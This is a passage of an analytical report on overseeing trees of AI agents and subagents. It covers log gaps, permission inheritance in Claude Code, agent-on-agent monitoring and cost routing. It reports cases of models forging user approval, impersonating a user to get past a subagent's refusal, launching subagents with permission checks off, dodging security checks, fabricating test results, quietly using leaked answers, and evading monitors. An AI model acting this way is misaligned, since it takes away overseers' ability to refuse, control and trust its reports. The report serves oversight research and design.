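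Even when every agent keeps a log, the logs can be hard to connect. Claude Code gives each subagent its own file, and a session started from the terminal has a separate log. An investigator may have to match a command in one log with the opening of another, perhaps on a different machine, by comparing times and wording. Registries and lineage records could make that link automatic. The investigator also needs the parent's log to check whether the parent distorted the operator's instructions, because the subagent's log contains only the parent's version.

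In October 2026, Anthropic was moving internal agents to "centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This suggests that at least some of those agents had been running without central management.

### Records that nobody reads

Operators can overlook even what they are shown. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval. But operators probably pay even less attention to subagent transcripts, because a transcript doesn't interrupt the work and wait for an answer as a permission request does.

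Anthropic's investigations show that events are hard to reconstruct later, even for a company with full access to its records. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Anthropic had found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on an AI search, which missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the missing set in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident,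 from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work, so people will read hardly any of them.

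A model can read them all, but it can also misinterpret them. Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents and found that the monitors would have missed the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model's written reasoning led the monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated.

These incidents were easier to reconstruct than the work of an agent tree would be, because each run involved a single agent and one transcript covered all of it. If the agent had divided an attack among subagents, each transcript might have shown only a harmless-looking piece, and someone would have had to recognise that the pieces belonged together.

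A less serious case took 72 days to come to light. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of its four categories. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the website gave no description. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

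Claude submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police say Anthropic told them it discovered the submission on 28 September, and that they first heard of it on 7 October. According to Anthropic's statement, the police were told on 8 October. The tip had gone to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, so its recipients hadn't noticed it either. Claude Code's default 30-day retention period would have ended six weeks before the discovery, and the transcript would have been deleted. Anthropic evidently kept its records for longer, since it could quote the tip word for word.

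The discovery also came 19 days after Anthropic published the results of its search through 481 million transcripts. Even if that search covered this test, Anthropic was looking for break-ins, not false statements on public forms. Searching more transcripts helps only if the searcher knows what to look for. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

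### Gaps in testing before release

Operators could manage with less visibility if developers had already thoroughly tested how models behave in groups. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which another Claude model put Fable 5.1 in simulated situations and probed for bad behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that these sessions had "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios" and of very long tasks. In the multi-agent scenarios, the investigating model plays every other agent, which Anthropic acknowledges may not reproduce how real groups behave.

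One likely reason is that a model playing every part has information about the whole situation. A real subagent has little information beyond what its parent wrote in the prompt, and the resulting misunderstandings are hard to simulate. A simulated group also can't reproduce what happens when hundreds of agents each make a small mistake. Anthropic tests how well its models direct other agents, but it treats this as a capability and covers it in a separate part of the system card.

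Anthropic concedes that the internal tests also failed to catch the break-ins. Each break-in involved only one agent, the situation the tests cover best, so the tests are unlikely to do better with groups of agents.

### Whether software leaves better records than people

Human organisations are also hard to see into. A manager with 1,364 people below them has no transcript of anyone's working day and can't search every conversation for a phrase. Software agents, however, do most of their work in text, which costs little to store. This is why Anthropic could still find a January incident in August.

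Investigators can also restart an AI agent from an earlier point and change what it sees, which they cannot do with a human organisation. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, restarting it from various points in its transcript with different evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Partly because of these experiments, it now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion.

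However, Anthropic had transcripts of the three incidents in July, including the models' written reasoning, and still drew a conclusion from them that it later regretted. It has also questioned Mythos 5 about the incident. The model's answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them.

Agents can also corrupt the records they keep. In one session, Fable 5.1 was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic found erratic behaviour of this kind in fewer than 0.001% of the responses it checked and considers it fairly harmless. But anyone relying on that counter would have believed that a person was paying attention.

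Companies keep poor records of what people do all day, but they generally know who works for them, who hired them and what they have access to, because hiring takes weeks and involves contracts and a payroll. A software agent can start another with a single command. In akashchekka's example, the whole quantum computing report, including the work of its four specialists, took 38 seconds. Agents can leave an excellent record of what they did and spent if their harness logs them and keeps the logs, but this doesn't help with agents that the operator doesn't know exist.

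## How instructions and permissions change on the way down

When an agent starts a subagent, it passes down a task, such as finding out why a web service crashes, and some authority to act, such as permission to change files, restart a server or post a comment in somebody's name. The harness enforces part of that authority through the permission mode. The rest depends on what the user has said, which a new subagent usually learns only from its parent.

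Instructions and permissions can change as agents delegate to subagents, even when every agent is trying to finish the user's job. Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another* that an agent can keep a legitimate goal while its workarounds exceed the authority it received for the original task. An operator who checked only the goal would miss this.

### How a vague request becomes a precise order

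Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, adapted from an internal incident log, of agents that did more than the user meant. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic calls behaviour overeager when the agent understands the user's goal but takes steps the user would not approve.

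A parent agent between the user and the subagent makes such errors harder to catch. Suppose the user makes a vague request, and the parent finds twelve old branches on the server and tells a subagent to delete them. The subagent receives a precise list of names and can't tell that the user never chose them. Anthropic explains that the parent's instruction takes the place of a user message inside the subagent, so the task looks fully authorised.

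In auto mode, Claude Code's automatic permission mode, a classifier therefore checks the instruction when an agent delegates it, while it is still recognisable as an agent's choice. On 15 June 2026, Anthropic closed a gap in this check that had let a subagent request a blocked action without review.

### Orders the user never gave

Claude Code also limits whose messages count as the user's approval. On 6 June, Anthropic stopped messages between separate Claude sessions from carrying the user's authority. Since 1 July, subagents have treated a parent's message as ordinary task instructions, but never as the user's approval.

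Fable 5.1 tried to get around a subagent's refusal based on the same principle. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a user inside the company had told Fable 5.1 to "post" a review of a proposed code change, but the subagent refused to post it without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 reasoned that the subagent had refused because "a peer's message isn't consent", and that a new session might treat the same instruction as coming from the user if it arrived as the opening prompt.

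It then tried to start a new subagent with a message that named the user and was written as if the user had sent it. In the message, the supposed user claimed to have written the review and its six comments, asked for them to be posted under the user's own identity, and told the subagent not to ask for confirmation again. The real user had written neither the review nor the comments. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

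The user probably wanted the review posted, so the task had hardly changed. But Fable 5.1 had invented the claim of authorship and the instruction to skip confirmation. If the attempt had worked, colleagues would have believed a person had written comments they may never have read.

In another case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. Fable 5.1 passed the check by quoting words the user had never written, so that it could delete a job and free its computing power. Anthropic doesn't report that anything blocked the deletion. A check can't detect false approval if it relies on the agent's own account of what the user said.

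Subagents may also be too quick to accept such accounts. In Anthropic's automated tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. It ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, but a subagent that follows its constraints can still act on a false claim that the user has lifted them.

A harness can help by recording where each piece of text came from. When a workflow script writes a subagent's prompt, Claude Code marks the text as the script's, so the auto mode classifier doesn't count it as a request from the user. Anthropic explains that the keyword "ultracode" starts a workflow only if a person typed it, not if it appears in a scheduled task or in a comment relayed from a code review.

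In November, Anthropic also changed the instructions Claude receives when safeguards stop a subagent. Claude should now retry with a narrower prompt or tell the user, instead of doing the subagent's work itself. This gives the parent agent a legitimate way to respond, but it is only an instruction, which Claude may not follow.

### Agents with their checks switched off

An agent can also try to give a subagent more authority than the agent itself has. Fable 5.1 was running in auto mode when it tried to start a new session to debug the Google Calendar tools, and it set the new agent to "bypassPermissions". Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends that setting only for isolated containers and virtual machines, which limit what an agent can damage.

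Such cases made up less than 0.001% of the completions (single model responses) that Anthropic monitored. The system card is inconsistent about how far they went. Its summary describes the model launching subagents with permission checks disabled, but its detailed account describes the model "creating and planning to execute" scripts that would do so. Auto mode blocked the only example given, so it is unclear whether any of these subagents ever ran.

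Workarounds of safety checks, including the misreported orders, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Attempts to get past broken checks were also below 0.01%. In one such attempt, a malfunctioning security check was blocking all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands, and Fable 5.1 rewrote a routine command so that the check wouldn't recognise it. Auto mode blocked this attempt too.

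These cases fit Anthropic's view that the model was only trying to finish the user's task, since the user had asked for both the review to be posted and the calendar tools to be debugged. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. However, the model controls the content of its written reasoning better than most earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

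Anthropic says Fable 5.1 probably circumvents restrictions less often than Mythos 5, but may be slightly more inclined to distort the user's intent when it instructs subagents. The company adds that changes in its safeguards and subagent instructions could explain the difference.

Approval requests exist so that a person can say no. Even if Anthropic is right about the agent's motive, a false approval takes that chance away from the operator.

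### When the harness passes on the wrong permissions

Permissions can also widen without the model misbehaving. In June 2026, the security company PromptArmor examined Claude Code's dynamic workflows. Anthropic's documentation stated that workflow subagents always ran in "acceptEdits" mode, which allows limited file editing without approval, whatever mode the user's session was in. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* reports that in version 2.1.168 the subagents inherited the session's mode instead. If the user had switched off approval requests, every subagent could run commands, send data over the network and edit protected files without asking.

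PromptArmor published the finding shortly before 8 June, when Anthropic was due to turn workflows on for all users. A workflow could start up to 1,000 agents, and PromptArmor warned that organisations might approve the feature believing those agents had limited access.

Anthropic has since corrected the documentation, but the inheritance remains. Anthropic now says that workflow subagents follow the same rules as other subagents. The table shows those rules for four common modes, as set out in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

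| Main conversation's mode | What runs without the user's approval | Subagent's mode |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Manual, unless the subagent's definition sets another mode |
| acceptEdits | Reading, file edits and common file commands | acceptEdits |
| auto | Anything the safety checks allow | auto |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | bypassPermissions |

In the last three modes, Claude Code ignores any stricter mode set in the subagent's definition. Anthropic warns that subagents may behave with fewer constraints than the main agent, and that inheriting "bypassPermissions" gives them full access to the system. An operator can still take tools away from a subagent, and rules that forbid particular actions apply in every mode.

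Starting with version 2.1.267, according to Anthropic, a definition can no longer put a subagent in "bypassPermissions" while the main conversation is in Manual mode. In earlier versions, a subagent could apparently run with almost no approval requests even while the user was approving the main agent's actions.

Restrictions on models had a similar gap. A company can give Claude Code a list of permitted models, perhaps to control costs or because it has approved only some for confidential data. At first, the list did not apply to the models agents chose for their subagents. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.172, which also introduced nested subagents, according to release notes reproduced by Matins, a site that summarises software updates.

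Two days later, Anthropic added a setting that extends the list to the default model and stops users and projects from widening it. If an agent picks a blocked model for a subagent, Claude Code now substitutes a permitted one. Anthropic describes a warning about this only for subagents directly below the main conversation in an interactive session, so the operator of a deeper tree may not notice the substitution.

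Version 2.1.172 fixed two other faults in permissions. Background agents could sometimes read another project's settings, including its record of what the user had approved and trusted. Some rules containing wildcards had also never worked, so an operator who had forbidden agents to fetch pages from any subdomain of a website may have had no protection. Matins counts the wildcard fix as the third recent one to how Claude Code matches permission rules.

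At least one restriction still doesn't carry down to subagents. According to Anthropic's documentation, an operator can list the kinds of subagent that the main agent may start, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's own definition.

A harness fault affects every run with the same settings, whereas the model misreports instructions only occasionally. But a harness fault is easier to fix than a model's tendency to misreport, because the developer can usually correct it in one update and then test that the correction works.

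### What a low rate means at high volume

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent trees a day, each with 20 agents that produce 50 completions apiece. That makes a million completions a day. If 0.01% of them involved a workaround, the daily number would be

$$1{,}000 \times 20 \times 50 \times 0.0001 = 100$$

At 0.001%, the company would also see ten attempts or plans a day to start agents with their checks off. For a single tree, the chance of at least one workaround is

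$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

if each completion carries the same independent risk.

These figures are illustrative. Anthropic gives only upper bounds, so the true rates could be much lower, though the monitoring may have missed some cases. Its internal traffic includes test transcripts and may not resemble another company's. The events probably cluster in runs where something blocks the agent, so most trees would have none and a few would have several.

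The headline rate is also measured across all completions, most of which never run into a refusal or a broken check and so give the agent nothing to work around. If one completion in 1,000 did, a rate of 0.01% across all completions would mean a workaround in 10% of those cases. An operator whose agents often hit obstacles should therefore expect a higher rate than the headline one.

Auto mode would stop many of the attempts. Anthropic tested it on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it missed about nine, or 17%. At that rate, 17 of the 100 daily workarounds would get through. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, and Anthropic may have improved the classifier since.

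In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A false claim of consent could cause the same error, but the classifier also reads the user's messages, so it can sometimes check the claim against what the user actually wrote. Many of the workarounds that got through would be harmless, such as a routine command that avoids a broken check, but a harmful one could be among them.

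### Who answers for an act three levels down

Suppose an operator asks an agent to cut a company's storage costs. The agent starts a subagent to look for unused data. That subagent starts a second one to examine the sales department's files, and the second starts a third to clear out old archives. The third subagent deletes records that customers still need.

None of these agents can compensate the customers, and their sessions may be over before anyone notices the loss, so a person or an organisation has to answer for it. The obvious candidate is the operator, who set the agents to work and chose their permission mode. The number of agents between the operator and the deletion shouldn't matter to the customers.

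Existing identity systems are poorly suited to agents. Wang, in *When Software Becomes a User*, observes that they assume every credential has a human behind it, a stable role, a limited session and "someone accountable afterward". Agents may act for many users, start subagents and run for hours without supervision. Companies then tend either to give an agent a long-lived account and hope nothing goes wrong, or to restrict it so tightly that it can't finish its work.

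One alternative is to give each agent its own identity, linked to the person it works for. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Michael Grinich argued that the human should remain accountable while the system enforces stricter limits on the agent. An agent with all of a person's permissions has too much power. Narrowing permissions at each step would go further, and could have prevented the third subagent from deleting anything.

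Even if the operator is answerable to the customers, who should fix the cause depends on what went wrong. If the operator allowed deletions without approval, it should choose a stricter setting. If a parent agent turned "find unused data" into "delete it", or claimed an approval that nobody gave, the operator can add checks, but only the model's developer can train the model to stop. If the harness gave the subagent wider permissions than its documentation described, the harness's maker has to correct the permissions or the documentation. Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, but some operators combine a model and a harness from different suppliers, each of which could blame the other.

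Deciding among these explanations requires good records. Anthropic says Claude Code's subagent panel shows the whole tree, with a path from each subagent back to the main conversation. The panel shows which agent started which, but not whether the claims in their instructions were true. If Fable 5.1's attempt to post the review had succeeded, the new subagent's transcript would have opened with an order in the user's name, and the published review would have carried the user's identity. An investigator who read only the transcript and the review would have blamed the user for claims that Fable 5.1 had made up.

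## When agents monitor other agents

An agent that hands work to subagents needs a way to track their work. It may check whether a job is still running, read a log, or start another subagent to review the result. Most of these checks are *operational monitoring*, which shows whether the work is running and passes its technical tests, rather than *oversight*, which shows whether the work is what the human wanted and allowed.

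Checking whether a job ran without errors and checking whether it did what the operator asked can give opposite results. Suppose an operator wants lower storage costs, and a subagent three levels down deletes records that customers still need. A monitoring script would correctly report that the job finished without errors and that storage use fell. Someone would have to compare the deletion with the operator's request to find the problem.

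In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make a different distinction, between monitoring outcomes and monitoring processes. Outcome monitoring checks only the finished result, while process monitoring tracks the intermediate steps, methods and resources used. Process monitoring takes more resources, but oversight often depends on it because an unauthorised step may leave no trace in the result. It isn't enough on its own, though, because a script that checks every minute whether a subagent is still running monitors the process but doesn't check whether the subagent's actions are authorised.

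### The checks agents set up

The simplest check is a script that watches a job. Claude Code's Monitor tool does this. According to notes by One Inc, Claude writes a small script, runs it in the background and returns to the conversation when something happens, such as a new line in a log. The script follows the same permission rules as Claude's other terminal commands. In an example on skills.sh, Claude also acts on what it finds. When a development server crashes, Claude reads the error, changes the code and restarts the server. If the user asks for repeated checks without setting an interval, Claude picks one.

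| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Script that polls and restarts a job | Whether the job is running | A job that runs smoothly but does the wrong thing |
| Work log | What the agent recorded | Steps the agent left out or misdescribed |
| Reviewer subagent | Whether the work fits the parent's brief | A mistake in the brief |
| Small model that checks a completion condition | Whether the condition seems to hold | Anything the condition leaves out |

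In the last of these, someone states a condition such as "all tests pass". After each turn, a small, cheap model checks whether the condition holds, and the agent carries on if it doesn't. If the small model is given only the conversation, its check depends on the agent's account of the tests, which may be false. An early version of Mythos 5.1, the form of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, once rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game in a session where it couldn't run any code. It wrote in its notes that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it represented this claim as made up.

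A reviewer subagent comes closest to oversight, but it usually learns about the task from the parent. If the parent has changed "find unused data" to "delete unused data", the reviewer may confirm that the deletion was thorough. It would need to see the operator's original instruction to notice the change. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent may hesitate to challenge a request because of sycophancy and its training to follow instructions.

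Some designs use a reviewer to decide when to involve a person. A course by Anthropic describes automated software maintenance in which a fixed check or an "adversarial reviewing agent" between stages either lets the work continue or sends it to a human. Such a reviewer contributes to oversight only if it can recognise a decision that a human should make, which is much harder than recognising a failed test.

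There is little public evidence of agents writing monitoring scripts entirely unasked. In the skills.sh example, the user asks Claude to watch the server. One Inc describes Claude choosing to write a script, but with a tool that the harness provides for that purpose. In Willison's scrollbar session, Fable 5 wrote a web server unasked, but the server measured a web page rather than another agent.

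The displays that harnesses give people can also emphasize operational information. Claude Code's agent view shows the state of each session, but according to Anthropic it doesn't list the session's subagents as separate rows. A session marked as working may therefore be running one agent or twenty.

### Tests in place of a supervisor

An experiment at Anthropic shows how far good tests can replace human monitoring. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

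Carlini chose the number of agents and gave some of them special roles, such as removing duplicate code, so this was not a self-built hierarchy. No agent directed the others. Each one chose its next task and claimed it by writing a file to a shared folder. A short script restarted Claude whenever a session ended. Once, an agent accidentally ran a command that killed both itself and the script. Any monitor that runs where an agent can reach it could be killed the same way.

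Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, which included existing compiler test suites and scripts that built well-known open-source programs. Carlini also watched for Claude's mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. When the agents began breaking old features as they added new ones, Carlini built a system to check that each change left existing code working. The agents could work without constant supervision only because Carlini kept adding tests for the problems that came up.

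The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is one huge program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini wrote a new test that used GCC, an established compiler, to compile a random majority of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault probably involved Claude's share of the files, and further rounds could narrow it down. This let the agents work on different bugs at the same time.

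The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites and built a working Linux kernel for three families of processor. Passing those tests left several weaknesses:

- Its code ran less efficiently with every optimisation switched on than GCC's code did with every optimisation switched off.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's versions for the demonstration.
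- New features and fixes still frequently broke old features, so tests that could detect such damage didn't enable the agents to avoid it.
- It used GCC to produce one part of Linux.

The last weakness is the most relevant to oversight. On one processor family, one piece of Linux's start-up code can be at most 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that piece. Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies and says that Claude "simply cheats here". A test that checks only whether Linux starts would still pass.

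Newer models also take shortcuts that tests can't detect. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into the files it was working on. 70.1% of the time, it used a leaked solution without telling the user. The copied code may be good, but a parent agent that sees only the test results can't tell whether its subagent solved the problem or copied the answer.

Checks also slow work down, which tempts people to remove them. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an experiment by the coding company Cursor in which hundreds of agents at a time built a web browser. An early version had an independent "judge" agent that decided whether the work was complete. Lin's team removed it because the agents seemed reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do. The lead agent then began to stop at random and claim completion too early. Lin attributes this to the agent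 having too many jobs at once, which now included judging whether the work was done.

The team also added an "integrator" to check quality before changes entered the shared code, but removed it after it became a bottleneck for hundreds of agents. The system made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. When the team required every change to be free of errors, a single typo could halt everything while many agents tried to fix it. Lin concluded that it was better to accept a small, steady error rate and clean up before release.

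That is a sensible way to treat typos, which another agent can correct an hour later, but a poor way to treat unauthorised actions, since nobody can unsend an email or easily recover deleted records. Tomašev and colleagues make the response depend on whether a failure is reversible. A reversible failure can trigger an automatic retry, but an irreversible failure in a critical task should stop the work or bring in a human.

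The browser agents also overlooked problems that Lin thinks people would have noticed, such as code that gradually used up memory or froze because its parts were waiting for each other. They used outside software libraries even though the browser was meant to be built from scratch. Lin blames the instructions, and a later run corrected the problem by listing the forbidden libraries in them. But an operator can list only the shortcuts they think of, so someone still has to notice the others.

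### Monitoring through intermediaries

In a deep tree, the first agent can't watch every subagent directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose *transitive monitoring*. Suppose agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. B monitors C and writes a short report on how C did. B signs the report cryptographically and sends it to A with its own progress update. A monitors how well B monitors C, perhaps with the help of an outside body that has certified B's methods, but doesn't monitor C directly.

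The signature proves that the report came from B and that nobody has altered it, but B can still sign a mistaken report. The paper's sample report also contains only operational data, listing C's task as completed with a quality score of 0.87 and five hours of processor time. A could receive a flawless series of such reports without learning that C had exceeded its permissions.

The proposal is designed partly for markets where A, B and C have different owners and B may not want to reveal its suppliers. Inside one operator's agent tree, C's transcript usually exists and the operator is entitled to read it, but the amount of reading is an obstacle. A could check B by comparing a few of B's reports with C's transcripts, or by planting some known faults in C's work. But small samples prove little. If B caught all ten planted faults, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as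 74%, because a monitor with that rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time.

Even good monitors lose a lot of information over several levels. The earlier figure of 53% for a deleted file required the agent at the bottom to own up. If its parent can find the problem itself, only the five agents above have to pass it on. With the same independent 90% chance for each, the chance that the operator hears of it is

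$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59%. For the operator to hear of 90% of problems, each of the five would have to pass on about 98%.

A uniform 90% is also optimistic for permission problems. A crash produces an error message that agents at every level can recognise, but an unauthorised deletion may look like a completed task. Once one agent reports it that way, the agents above have no clue that anything went wrong.

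### Shared blind spots

The 59% figure is based on the assumption that the monitors fail independently. Agents in one tree often run on the same model, so they are likely to overlook the same things. The effect of this overlap depends on how the operator arranges the monitors. The table compares a chain of five monitors, all of which must pass a problem on, with a panel of three reviewers who examine the same work separately. Each monitor or reviewer misses 10% of problems.

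| | Misses are independent | Half of each one's misses are common to all | All misses are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator hears of a problem through the chain | 59% | 72% | 90% |
| All three reviewers miss a problem | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |

Correlated misses let more problems reach the operator on average, because when one monitor in the chain recognises a problem, the others are more likely to recognise it and pass it on. But the problems that don't reach the operator are then always of the same kind. If the monitors' misses were independent, a fault that occurred ten times would almost certainly reach the operator at least once, but if the monitors shared all their misses, a fault in their blind spot could occur a thousand times without ever being reported to the operator.

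Having more reviewers on a panel helps much less when they tend to miss the same problems. If each reviewer misses one problem in ten, three independent reviewers would all miss the same problem only once in 1,000. If they share half their misses, the panel misses about one in 20, and adding ten more copies of the same model would hardly change that. An operator who sees three approvals from the same model may therefore have little more assurance than one approval would give.

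Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "cognitive monoculture", in which too little diversity among agents makes their failures more correlated. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results for the group. A monitor can also pick up an error from the transcript it reads, as Anthropic's new monitors did when they accepted Mythos 5's view that its environment was simulated.

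### Judging work by the same model

A monitor may also be too lenient towards models from its own family. Anthropic tests for this by asking a Claude model to grade transcripts that show unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorised actions. The model grades each transcript twice, once when told that Claude wrote it and once when told that another company's leading model did. Mythos 5.1 graded the transcripts about 0.1 points more leniently on a 10-point scale when told that Claude was the author. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind, which Anthropic describes as a collusion risk.

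A shift of 0.1 points would rarely change a verdict unless the score was already close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable. A small average shift can still include a few large ones, but the result gives little reason to fear that Claude models routinely cover for each other.

The test measures only how a label naming the author changes the grade for the same transcript, which is not enough to decide whether to trust such a monitor. If Mythos 5.1 fails to detect what is wrong with an action, it will give the same lenient grade whichever author the label names, and the measured bias will be zero. Shared blind spots could therefore be a much bigger problem than favouritism without showing up in this test.

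Using a different model reduces that problem, but the monitor can then be less capable than the agent it monitors. In SHADE-Arena, a test of covert behaviour, an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic used the older Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor, with the same prompt it uses to monitor its agents internally. In some of its evaluations of this kind, Mythos 5.1 was better at evading monitors than any other model tested. Agents in SHADE-Arena are told to be stealthy, so the test measures how well they can evade a monitor, not how likely they are to try. But it suggests that if an agent chose a cheaper model as the monitor to save money, its subagents might be able to evade it.

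A related model can still be a useful critic if it has good evidence. Before publishing its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft with discussions in the company's internal messaging channels, and allowed it to use subagents. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but listed several omissions, including two other observations of worrying behaviour and some known gaps in testing. Anthropic broadly agreed. Mythos 5 could find these omissions because it had access to the internal discussions as well as the draft. A parent agent that reads only its subagents' final reports lacks this kind of additional evidence.

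### What agents catch that people would not

The strongest argument for letting agents monitor each other is that people can't keep up. Lin's experiment peaked at 1,000 changes an hour, and a person who spent five minutes on each change would need 83 hours to review one hour's work. Anthropic likewise needed Claude to read the transcripts flagged in its search for break-ins. Even a monitor that misses 10% of faults, more than a careful human reader would, is better than no review.

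Agents are also good at finding patterns across many logs. Lin's team recorded every message, command and result, and used Cursor itself to search them. This helped them investigate why many agents were interfering with each other by running the same command to undo changes. Each of those commands might have looked reasonable in its own transcript. The agents helped people monitor more of the work, but people still decided what to change.

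Agents are best suited to monitoring other agents for faults with a clear test, such as a crashed server, a broken feature or a program that no longer compiles. A monitoring agent can find these at any hour, fix them and confirm that the fix worked. It can also usefully flag steps that another agent may not have had permission to take, but a lack of flags is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An operator can add its own monitor outside the hierarchy, so that the agents under review don't choose what that monitor reads.

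Monitors also give people more to keep track of. In *I Had 74 Daemons Running Because I Made One Claude Audit Another*, QuoLu describes a Claude that guessed the time and the contents of a configuration file instead of checking them with its tools. QuoLu set up a second Claude to catch such lapses and ended up with 74 background processes running.

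## How saving money can lead an agent to take resources

Every subagent, reviewer and background process in an agent tree costs money, so whoever controls the budget has a reason to give work to cheaper models. The savings can pay for more agents. More worryingly, an agent under pressure to keep its costs down might use computing power that someone else pays for. That would be a form of *resource acquisition*, which means obtaining compute, money, accounts or credentials beyond what the agent's operator gave it.

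### When a cheaper model pays

A simple kind of model routing tries a small model first, checks its answer, and calls a large model only if the answer fails the check. FrugalGPT, a research system from 2023, worked roughly this way, according to Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics*. If the small model succeeds with probability p, a subtask costs on average

$$c_{\text{small}} + c_{\text{check}} + (1-p) \cdot c_{\text{large}}$$

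Going straight to the large model costs the large model's price every time. Trying the small one first is therefore cheaper when

$$p \cdot c_{\text{large}} > c_{\text{small}} + c_{\text{check}}$$

In words, the small model's success rate times the large model's price must exceed the small model's price plus the cost of checking. Suppose the large model costs $1 per subtask, the small model $0.10 and the check $0.02, and the small model succeeds 80% of the time. The average cost is then

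$$0.10 + 0.02 + 0.20 \times 1.00 = 0.32$$

or 32 cents. At these prices, the small model would be worth trying even if it succeeded only 13% of the time.

The formula assumes the check catches every failure. If the check misses one failure in ten, 2% of the subtasks come back wrong. The average cost falls to 30 cents because the agent doesn't pay to redo those subtasks, so an agent that looked only at its spending would prefer the worse check.

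The prices also have to be prices per task, which can differ greatly from prices per token. Arize cites a test by the data company Databricks in which Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet 5 cost $2.09 per task, compared with $1.94 for Opus 4.8, and completed fewer of the tasks, so trying Sonnet 5 first would not save money.

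Other combinations do save money. Anthropic reports that a Fable 5 agent directing Sonnet 5 subagents kept 96% of an all-Fable team's score on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. But Arize, which sells tools for measuring agents, notes that the evidence for such designs comes from vendors reporting their own numbers. It also cites a comparison of ten methods for automatically choosing a suitable model for each query. Several of them did not reliably beat using the single best model for everything.

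### How savings enlarge the tree

An agent with a $100 budget can pay for 100 subtasks if it uses only the large model, or about 312 if each subtask costs 32 cents. If a separate agent does each piece of work and each check, the tree grows from 100 agents to about 686: 312 workers using the small model, 312 checkers and 62 workers using the large model. The operator spends the same $100 but has nearly seven times as many transcripts to oversee.

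This happens only if the agent spends what it saves. A job with exactly 100 subtasks would cost $32. But many jobs have no natural end, because there is always another source to read or test to run.

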